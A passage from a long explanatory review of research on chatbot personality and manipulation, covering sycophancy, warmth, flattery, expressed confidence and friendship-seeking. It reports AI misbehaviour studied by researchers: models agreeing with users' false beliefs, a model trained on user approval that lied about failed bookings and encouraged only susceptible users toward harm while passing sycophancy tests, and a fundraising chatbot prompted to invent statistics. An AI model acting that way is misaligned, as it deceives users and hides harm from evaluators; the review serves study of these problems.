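The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight, but coldness rose in all eight too, significantly in five. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 64% to 7% on sycophancy and from 5% to 42% on coldness. Another prompt asked for firmness about the facts together with warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. The researchers tried it on four models:

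| Model | Sycophancy, ordinary prompt | Sycophancy, warm and firm prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

None of the four became colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so these results show what is possible, not what a typical developer would achieve. The users were simulated and a language model did the scoring, although its scores matched those of human judges about as closely as the judges' scores matched one another. The accuracy-first prompt still produced less sycophancy in every model, so some of the trade-off remained.

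Shi and colleagues got similar results with prompts for older models. In one prompt, they called warmth "a style choice, not a truth modifier" and told the model never to agree with a false claim to be supportive. Compared with a prompt that forbade emotional language, it made GPT-4o-mini and Llama 8B slightly more empathetic in answers to mental health questions, and more accurate on TruthfulQA. It also made both much more honest on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. It did not eliminate sycophancy on opinion questions, where Llama 8B still sided with the user 85% of the time.

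Training can also match the tone to the task. Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled their tests. One version had only warm replies, while the other had direct replies for maths, firm ones for corrections, professional ones for medicine and warm ones only for emotional support. With this closer match to the tests, the always-warm version did little damage to factual accuracy, which fits their explanation of the earlier losses. However, it made all three models 9 to 23 points less honest under pressure. Models trained on the varied version were 7 to 29 points more honest than those trained on the always-warm one. GPT-4o wrote each set of replies from scratch, so the two sets may differ in content as well as tone, and the honesty test had only 125 questions. Still, the results suggest that the problem is less warmth itself than using it everywhere.

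Rewarding empathy directly was less successful. Shi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward based mainly on empathy. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but factual recall and honesty each fell by about 6 points. The reward included a judgement of accuracy, but nothing checked the answers against the facts. This was a single training run with one small model.

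Anthropic says it wants Claude to respond with empathy and to tell users what is true rather than what they want to hear, though it has acknowledged a trade-off between warmth and reducing sycophancy. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, after training on examples of it, and that the improvement extended to other subjects. That is a large drop in a subject where people often want someone to take their side. But a lower sycophancy rate does not by itself show that the model stayed as warm. A company that claims to have reduced sycophancy without losing warmth should publish measurements of both for the same model, along with the results for sad users and for users who state a false belief.

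### From false affirmation to manipulation

Some of the warm models' errors are more troubling than ordinary wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues asked the same model each question with and without the user's false belief. When a model answers correctly without the belief but wrongly with it, the error is probably not due to ignorance. As with the café plan, a model that changes its answer to suit the user misrepresents the reasons for believing that answer, which is one sign of a manipulative message.

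Only part of the warmth effect comes from agreeing with users' false beliefs. The gap between warm and original models widened by about 3.4 points when users stated a false belief, and most of the rest consists of mistakes the warm models made when users stated no belief.

These experiments also do not show that the replies influenced anyone, because the messages came from templates or a simulated user. Real users might believe a warm reply more readily than a neutral one, or they might discount it as flattery. Only trials that vary the tone while holding the content fixed can settle this.

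## Flattery and unearned agreement

One such trial is part of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026). The paper is about social sycophancy, which can occur even when a model contradicts what the user says. For example, a chatbot that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" flatters the user while disagreeing with their statement.

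### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues put three sets of prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

- **Everyday advice (3,027 questions):** People who answered these questions affirmed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of cases. The models' average was 48 points higher.
- **Conflicts (2,000 posts):** These came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others vote on who was in the wrong. The voters had blamed the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
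- **Harmful actions (6,560 statements):** One user planned to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models affirmed 47% of such actions.

The study's best-known result is that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than people did. That figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the advice questions, the models affirmed users about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did.

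The Decoder quotes a typical case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top human reply explained that when a park has no bins, visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

Cheng and colleagues calculated the 87% only from replies that clearly affirmed the user or clearly did not. For a typical model, these made up 885 of the 3,027 advice replies. According to the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the language model that sorted the replies could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. When the remaining replies were counted in other ways, the models still affirmed users much more often than people did.

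The 51% figure is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because the models had to choose between two verdicts, and a model answering at random would also have sided with the poster about half the time. To distinguish flattery from poor moral judgement, researchers could also present the same dispute from the other party's side, since a flattering model would side with both.

### What agreement does to people

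The three experiments had 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined that they had posted about one of four disputes on Reddit and read one reply, which either affirmed what they had done or agreed with Reddit voters that it was wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

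Participants then rated how far they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Both ratings used a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares people who got the affirming replies with people who got the critical ones:

| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a: imagined dispute, two tones | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
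| 2b: imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| 3: real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The point differences are more informative than the percentages, which depend on where the scale starts. If the scale had run from 0 to 6, the same 2.04-point rise would have been an 89% increase instead of 62%. The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to real use. People know more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, so a chatbot's verdict may influence them less.

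Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and did not check who later apologised. Their closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with 50% of those who read an affirming reply.

People also preferred replies that affirmed them, rating these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusting their source more. In the live chat, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. Labelling the reply as AI-written lowered trust in it but did not protect people from its influence. The effect was stronger in people who saw the adviser as objective.

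### The same verdict in two tones

Experiment 2a varied whether the reply was affirming or critical separately from how warm its tone was. According to the 2025 version, the researchers started with GPT-4o's affirming answers and had it write critical ones in the same style, using the human voters' arguments. GPT-4o then rewrote both kinds in the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you", without changing the content. Each participant read one of the four resulting types of reply.

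The model's verdict shifted people's responses by about two points. Its tone had no statistically significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, and a friendly tone did not make the flattery significantly more or less effective. Tone affected only moral trust (belief in the model's integrity), where friendliness narrowed the gap between affirming and critical replies.

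Tone may still have an effect even though the result was not significant. Cheng and colleagues estimated the effect of the verdict on participants' sense of being right to within about 0.32 points either way, and the estimate for tone should be about as precise, since roughly half the participants saw each tone. By the formula used earlier for sample sizes, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.46 points. It could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 points, but was very unlikely to miss one nearly as large as the verdict's.

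This is the most important result so far for the claim that personality predicts manipulation. Only the replies that told people they were right left them more convinced of their innocence. Warmth, in the sense defined earlier, had at most a small effect on its own. A regulator who screened chatbots for friendliness would therefore have flagged the warm reply that told people they were wrong and passed the neutral one that told them they were right.

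Warm chatbots may still do harm in practice, because fine-tuning models for warmth made them agree more often with false beliefs. That harm would come from the agreement rather than the tone, so agreement is the thing to measure and limit. Sycophancy is also a lasting, measurable tendency, so the claim that personality features predictably produce manipulative behaviour still holds for sycophancy but is much weaker for warmth.

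The experiment is a limited guide to friendly chatbots in general. Each person read only one reply about an imagined quarrel, and months of friendly conversation might build trust that one friendly reply cannot. The experiment also tested moral verdicts, not medical or financial advice.

Whether the affirming replies were manipulative depends on how people interpreted them. Participants described the sycophantic model as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one, so many of them mistook the praise for a real assessment, which fits the working definition of manipulation. In the live chat, however, the critical model was also following instructions, and it condemned people regardless of what they had done. Klenk considers influence manipulative when it disregards the other person's reasons, so both chatbots would qualify under his account.

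### Compared with what?

*In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in the same issue of Science, accepted that sycophantic AI distorts social judgements. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University was more critical in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter Science published in July. Meng doubted that highly rated online comments represent how people treat each other in real life, where "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026).

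Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that outsiders are a fair comparison because many users regard AI as a neutral outsider. A second group of human judges, recruited online, gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues left open whether friends would flatter more or less than strangers. The dispute affects the estimate of how much more sycophantic models are than people, but not the experiments, which compared one AI reply with another.

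A more serious problem is that the experiments had no neutral reply. If affirmation raises people's sense of being right by one point and criticism lowers it by one, the difference is two points, the same as if affirmation had raised it by two and criticism had no effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, and gave both the same instructions on tone. Among 1,099 participants, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so this result does not contradict theirs, but it suggests that criticism, as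 well as flattery, may have produced some of the gap they found.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compares using a chatbot with having none. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest a sum. They first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or to none, and made their choice.

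The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82.3% had predicted that AI advice would drive the two sides further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. On matters of taste or morality, users who move away from their first inclination have not necessarily improved their answer.

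The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less than the other version did, but it left them no further apart than having no chatbot. Flattery therefore made the advice less helpful, but not worse than no advice. Someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot needs the comparison with no chatbot, while a regulator deciding whether a company should have made its chatbot less sycophantic needs the comparison between the two versions.

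None of the 30 tasks involved a quarrel with a friend, where the chatbot receives only one side of the story and can offer few facts. The benefit that Conlon and Schwardmann found may therefore be weakest in the situations that Cheng and colleagues studied.

### Politics, friendships and selective evidence

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because they felt validated, and tended not to notice the bias. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, while models instructed to be sycophantic or disagreeable sometimes did.

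The best evidence on effects that build up over time is a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day or had no chatbot. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users spent no less time with other people. Unlike participants in the political experiments, they also did not rate themselves significantly higher than the average person.

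The difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had registered this outcome as exploratory. They suggest that the chatbot made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. They base this on a mediation analysis, which, for the reasons given earlier, cannot establish the cause. Still, the trial held tone constant, so it adds to the evidence that affirmation can affect people even when warmth does not differ.

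A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them, even when everything it says is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a task where people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers. In this task, a sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit the user's guess instead of picking at random from everything that fits the rule.

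Suppose the rule allows any whole number, but a user thinks it allows only even ones. To please the user, the chatbot offers 4, 10, 8, 2 and 16, all of which are correct examples. If the user assumes they were chosen at random, it is sound to reason that each was twice as likely under the "even" rule as under the real one. Five examples then raise the user's odds in favour of the "even" rule from 1 to 1 to 32 to 1, which leaves the user 97% sure of something false.

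In the experiment, 105 people used a GPT model that had not been instructed to flatter. Their confidence in their guesses rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, a small effect that varied widely between people (standard deviation 22.7). The effect still matters for testing, because testers who checked only for false statements would miss it.

### Why training on approval breeds flattery

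Training on ratings can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives this from the standard formula for an ideally trained model:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × *e*^(*β* × reward)

*β* is how strongly training favours high rewards, and "∝" means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In an invented example, a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time before training, and agreeing earns a reward of 1 while correcting the user earns 0. With *β* = 1, the weight on agreement becomes 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and the weight on correction stays at 0.8, so after rescaling the model agrees 40% of the time. With *β* = 2, it agrees 65% of the time.

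The formula also shows when the problem does not arise. If correcting the user earns the reward of 1 instead, agreement falls from 20% to 8% with *β* = 1. Training that rewards agreement amplifies a tendency the model already has, so if the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, say once in 1,000 replies, even *β* = 2 raises the rate only to about 0.7%.

The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models, which are programs that predict which replies people will prefer, score agreement above correction. They took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, a large share for questions with a known right answer.

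The researchers conjecture that flattery gets worse when users rate the answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to reward a reply that agrees with it. Paid raters judging other people's questions are less likely to share the mistake. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up clicks from users are a riskier signal than paid ratings. The researchers also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief, which would require a reliable way to detect such agreement during training.

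### Learning whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train directly on users' approval. They used simulated users, played by language models, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a small Llama model. After a few rounds of training, it had learned different tactics for different tasks:

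- As a therapist, it encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs or violence.
- When a flight booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

The most worrying result came from therapy conversations in which the researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice.

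The usual remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety training data barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then tried to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no change after the training, and showed none in the version where 2% of users were gameable.

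All the users were simulated, and the researchers had built them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what such training can produce, not how often commercial training produces it. The result is also a problem for any forecast based on a chatbot's average personality, because a model can have an ordinary sycophancy score and still manipulate the one user in fifty who is most susceptible.

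### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of flattery in a commercial product. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. Besides paying compliments, the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI introduced the thumbs-up signal along with several other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The episode fits the theory of amplification, but because the changes were made together, it does not show how much user ratings contributed. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

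OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the sycophancy in GPT-4o. Automated tests gave good results, and the A/B test was a poor check on flattery because it measured what users liked. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not include a test for it.

So OpenAI knew about the general danger but had not predicted the effect of this update. Ordinary use revealed the problem within days, so a sycophancy test might have caught it. OpenAI later said it would add such tests and treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

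### Compliments and agreement are separate habits

A company that wants to reduce sycophancy has to decide which behaviour to reduce. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* compares three: agreeing with a user who is right, agreeing with a user who is wrong, and praising the user. The researchers used simple sums and factual questions that the models could demonstrably answer correctly. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, a model might call the user brilliant, accept the answer, or do both.

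They then found the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to each behaviour, using the same subtraction that produces a persona vector. Two directions have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In the early layers, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one had a similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07. By then the model represented the two kinds of agreement differently, even though the replies can look alike. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both in every layer.

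Steering can change one behaviour without changing the others, so a company could remove the gushing compliments that users complain about and still have a model that endorses users' mistakes.

*Gotta Catch them all* further divides agreement by apparent motive into warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. The researchers had a Gemma 2 model respond to 948 situations involving social pressure while playing characters with each motive. From layer 14 onwards, the model's activations separated the three motives perfectly. The separation was still 96.7% accurate when only the situation supplied the motive, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect the different character descriptions in the prompts.

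The text of the replies revealed much less. A language model given only the text identified approval-seeking in 72% of cases but conflict avoidance in only 19%. The three kinds also shared a large component, and removing the directions specific to one kind changed the tested model's output by less than 7%. This evidence, from one model, supports distinct kinds of agreement but not the idea that each can be turned on or off independently. Outside testers see only text, so they would do better to count unwarranted agreement than to try to infer its cause.

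### Newer models

Market pressure has not obviously made flattery worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. The average model was about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment. Participants also found the extra-sycophantic version of that chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

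That seems to conflict with the preference for affirmation in the Science study and with a test by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 54.6% of 500 people chose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one. Most likely, people enjoy validation only up to a point, and existing products are already near that point. Companies would then have little commercial reason to add flattery or remove what is there.

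Developers report some progress. Anthropic says it halved sycophancy in relationship guidance, the kind of conversation that Cheng and colleagues studied. The comparison of 102 models offers limited reassurance because it used only first replies and could have missed the failures under repeated pressure that Pulipaka and colleagues found in recent models.

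## Assertiveness, authority and expressed confidence

A chatbot that never flatters anyone can still mislead people by sounding surer than it should. Assertiveness means speaking with authority and few signs of doubt, whether or not the content justifies it. Researchers usually study authority and expressed confidence separately. Authority is the general manner of an expert or a boss, while expressed confidence is how certain a chatbot sounds about a particular answer. The evidence that expressed confidence affects people is much stronger than the evidence that authority does.

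### Eight charity chatbots

In the charity experiment from *The Bots of Persuasion*, each of the 360 participants chatted for three minutes with "Alex", a GPT-4o chatbot that raised money for a fictional wildlife charity. Alex came in eight versions, one for each combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The prompts told authoritative versions to cite data, say "we" and ask no questions, and told submissive versions to hesitate, apologise and say "I". Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

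Donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions (*p* = .07, meaning that differences this large would arise about 7% of the time if the versions had no effect). Authority accounted for only about 0.05% of the variation in donations. Pessimistic versions drew slightly more money than optimistic ones (*p* = .05), but this accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

The result for authority is weak evidence because many people did not notice the intended level of authority. In a treatment check, 193 other people chatted with the same chatbots and said which traits they had noticed. They recognised the intended attitude 89% of the time and the reasoning style 74% of the time, but the level of authority only 59% of the time. Authority was recognised least often in the optimistic, submissive versions. Only 12 of the 51 people who tried one called it submissive, perhaps because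 cheerfulness sounds confident. Word counts also suggest that the difference in authority was hard to notice. The submissive versions said "I" more often, but the researchers found no significant difference in words that express certainty.

About 77% of people who met an authoritative version perceived it as authoritative, but so did at least 40% of those who met a submissive one. The treatment therefore changed what at most 38 people in 100 perceived. With 180 people on each side, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in donations of about 0.3 standard deviations. If authority works only on people who notice it, its effect on them would have to be roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more (0.3 ÷ 0.38) for the trial to have that chance. That is a large effect, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

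People recognised authority and submissiveness better in the pessimistic chatbots, and among these the submissive versions raised more than the authoritative ones. The interaction between the traits was not significant, so this difference may be due to chance, but it does not suggest that authority had a hidden persuasive effect.

The prompt also told all eight versions of Alex to make up realistic data and stories. Under the working definition, any version manipulated a donor who gave because of an invented statistic, whatever its tone. The trial can show which manner makes a dishonest fundraiser more effective, but it had no honest fundraiser for comparison.

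### Why trust did not explain the donations

Each extra point of trust in Alex went with participants giving €0.97 more, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. The researchers describe an indirect route from personality through perceptions to decisions, so a personality that wins trust might also win money, though these associations alone don't establish that.

The study's results count against this route. Participants rated pessimistic versions 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 points lower on competence. If trust and competence increased donations at the rates above, pessimism should have reduced donations by about €0.55 per person (0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92), but the pessimistic versions raised slightly more.

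Trust can be correlated with giving without causing it. Generous people may be more trusting. Participants also rated the chatbot after deciding on a donation, so some may have rated it highly because they had just donated. In either case, making a chatbot seem more trustworthy would not raise donations.

The researchers suggest that pessimistic chatbots put people in a bad mood, and that people then donated to feel better. Pessimistic versions did leave participants feeling worse, by 1.85 points, but participants who felt better gave more. Mood was also rated after the donation, so giving may have improved it, and the trial did not test the explanation directly. If this explanation is right, it would matter for regulation, because screening for charming or trustworthy personalities would miss chatbots that influence people by making them feel worse.

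### Authority in a voice

Speech can convey authority in more ways than text can, such as through a slow pace and a low pitch. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, tested five tones of a synthetic female voice speaking Mandarin: authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain. Their check that listeners perceived the intended tone went better than the charity trial's treatment check. Listeners picked the right tone from six options, including neutral, 72% of the time, but they were little better than chance at telling a normal version of a tone from an exaggerated one.

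In the main study, 36 people used a mock shopping site and a question-answering site. In some tasks, the voice promoted one product or one false statement among several options:

| Task and tone | Chose the promoted option, neutral voice | Normal tone | Exaggerated tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, authoritative | 2.9% | 35.3% | 61.7% |
| Questions, authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% | 76.4% |

Zhang and colleagues highlight an increase of 2,027.6%, from 2.9% to 61.7%. It is so large mainly because hardly anyone chose the product when the voice was neutral. The gain was 58.8 percentage points, close to the 54.6 points for the false statement, whose relative increase was only 240.5%.

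The researchers adjusted the wording to suit each tone, so the study can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the content. Even the smaller figure would be alarming if the voice alone had caused it. The neutral results for questions also ranged from 22.7% to 34.8% depending on which tone they were compared with, which suggests that the materials or chance mattered too. The participants were mostly in their early twenties, and the website was a simulation.

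The results for the other tones suggest that developers can't safely predict a tone's effect in one kind of persuasion from its effect in another. When the voice tried to persuade people to buy, a friendly tone raised their interest from 2.88 to 3.23 on a seven-point scale. When it tried to convince them of false information, a friendly tone lowered their trust from 4.91 to 4.42, and an urgent one lowered it from 4.78 to 3.85. One participant said that overly friendly voices resembled sales pitches.

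### How certain an answer sounds

The wording of a single answer can change how people use it. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases:

| Opening words | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
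| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each phrase was judged about 25 times. With so few judgements, chance could explain the gap between 84% and 96%, but not the gap between 4% and 96%.

According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people take plain statements as confident ones. A chatbot that answers "Yes, the medicines are safe together" is therefore being assertive even without using a word like "certain", and it must state any doubt explicitly to convey it.

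*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that an AI's certainty affected people's confidence in their own decisions. On a seven-point scale, participants were about 0.25 points more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Whether the AI's advice was correct made a difference of about 0.14 points. Both effects are small, but the AI's certainty affected participants' confidence at least as much as whether its advice was correct.

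The effect on wrong answers is most relevant here. In one test, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up online. Some worked without AI, while others saw answers from a supposed AI search engine. Half of those answers were wrong. For some of the people who saw them, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", with the rest of the text unchanged.

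On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI answered 65% correctly, compared with 33% for people who saw only unhedged AI answers. One reason is that people with unhedged AI answers searched the internet less often, for only 19% of the questions, compared with about 93% for people without AI.

People who saw some first-person hedges gave more correct answers overall (73%) than people who saw none (64%), but did no better than people without AI (74%). Exploratory comparisons within the group that saw hedges fit this main result. When the AI was wrong, people in that group were correct 52% of the time if its answer was hedged and 44% if it was not. When the AI was right, hedging lowered their accuracy from 92% to 89%.

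The hedges appeared at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. They helped because half the answers were wrong, which made almost any extra caution worthwhile. At the rates above, random first-person hedging would do more harm than good if fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. A company with a fairly accurate chatbot cannot protect its users by adding "I'm not sure" to every answer.

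### When confidence informs

A chatbot's confidence is useful when it goes up and down with accuracy. In an invented example, three chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Users follow 90% of the answers that sound sure and 50% of those that sound unsure.

| Chatbot | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Always sounds sure | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Sounds unsure about 25 answers at random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
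| Sounds unsure about 25 answers, 17 of them wrong | 69 of 80 | 11 of 20 |

Users of the second chatbot lose eight right answers and avoid two wrong ones, while users of the third lose three and avoid seven. The two chatbots are equally assertive on average, but the third's assertiveness helps users tell which answers are likely to be right.

Models often have the information they would need to behave like the third chatbot. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probability a model internally assigned to its answer with people's estimates of the chance that the answer was correct. Their experiments had 301 participants and used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to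 78% of the time. People who read the model's usual explanations rated the right one higher only about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions, they mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

The researchers then had the models write explanations that said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three different lengths. People's confidence rose with each increase in stated certainty. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot can therefore seem more reliable by writing more, even without assertive wording.

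Steyvers and colleagues simulated the effect of matching a model's wording to its internal confidence by keeping only the cases in which the two already matched. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. The simulation used existing data rather than a new trial. The models are also old, and newer ones may express their confidence better or worse, but how people respond to words like "sure" is less likely to have changed.

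Knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help participants find a better one. In the multiple-choice tests, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Most of them knew little about the subjects and had only the model's explanation to help them. An honest "I'm not sure" is more useful to someone who can then check elsewhere, for example by asking a pharmacist.

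### The pressure to sound sure

Chatbots express little doubt, even though honest doubt may help users. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Training on human ratings may favour convincing explanations, and a model that has committed to an answer may then write whatever text best fits it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* supports the first explanation, citing evidence that human raters often prefer replies that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. Overconfidence could then arise in the same way as sycophancy, without anyone asking for it.

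Designers also have a reason to want it. Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality on the Credibility*, had GPT-4 rewrite answers about a trip to Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film to express high or low levels of each Big Five trait. Then 190 people rated screenshots of the answers for credibility on a seven-point scale:

| Trait | Credibility, high level | Credibility, low level |
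|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 (no significant difference) |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 |

Extraversion includes assertiveness in the Big Five, and the researchers expected extraversion to make answers more credible. It made them less credible, perhaps because people do not want a lively, sociable search engine. Sounding energetic is evidently different from sounding sure. The neurotic answers were the ones full of doubt, with worries about each step of the recipe and questions such as "okay?" and "right?".

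The largest effect, for conscientiousness, is partly due to content. Although GPT-4 was instructed to keep the facts the same, the highly conscientious answers averaged 208 words against 141, and gave exact timings and alternative ingredients. Users may have found them more credible because they were better answers. The study also measured what people thought of an answer, not whether they acted on it, and the topic, spaghetti, was low-stakes.

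Byeon and colleagues advise designers to avoid wording that suggests uncertainty to keep a chatbot credible, although they warn that others could misuse their findings to make poor information believable. Following this advice literally would remove the hedges that helped people catch wrong medical answers. In that medical test, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future, even though it had served them better.

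Limiting assertiveness would not resolve the conflict, because it would also stop a chatbot from being firm when it should be, such as when telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Testers could instead sort a chatbot's answers by how sure they sound and count how many in each group are correct. If the sure answers are right 95% of the time and the unsure ones 40%, users can rely on the chatbot's tone to judge which answers to trust. If both groups are right 80% of the time, that tone misleads users about how well supported each answer is, whether the chatbot's general manner is modest or commanding.

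## Friendship-seeking and emotional appeals

A chatbot that is honest about its doubts can still influence people by acting like a friend. A chatbot is relationship-seeking when it invites a social bond, for example by joking, simulating emotion, talking about itself or showing interest in the user's life. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of this behaviour in two trials with a total of 3,534 UK adults.

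### A month with a friendlier chatbot

The researchers used a steering vector to give Llama 3.1 70B five levels of relationship-seeking, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unchanged model) to +1 (very friendly). Steering makes the style harder for users to change than prompting does. When simulated users asked for a different style midway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, and steered ones by less than 0.25. In a preliminary treatment check with 297 people, perceived friendliness rose steadily with the setting, and the replies stayed coherent.

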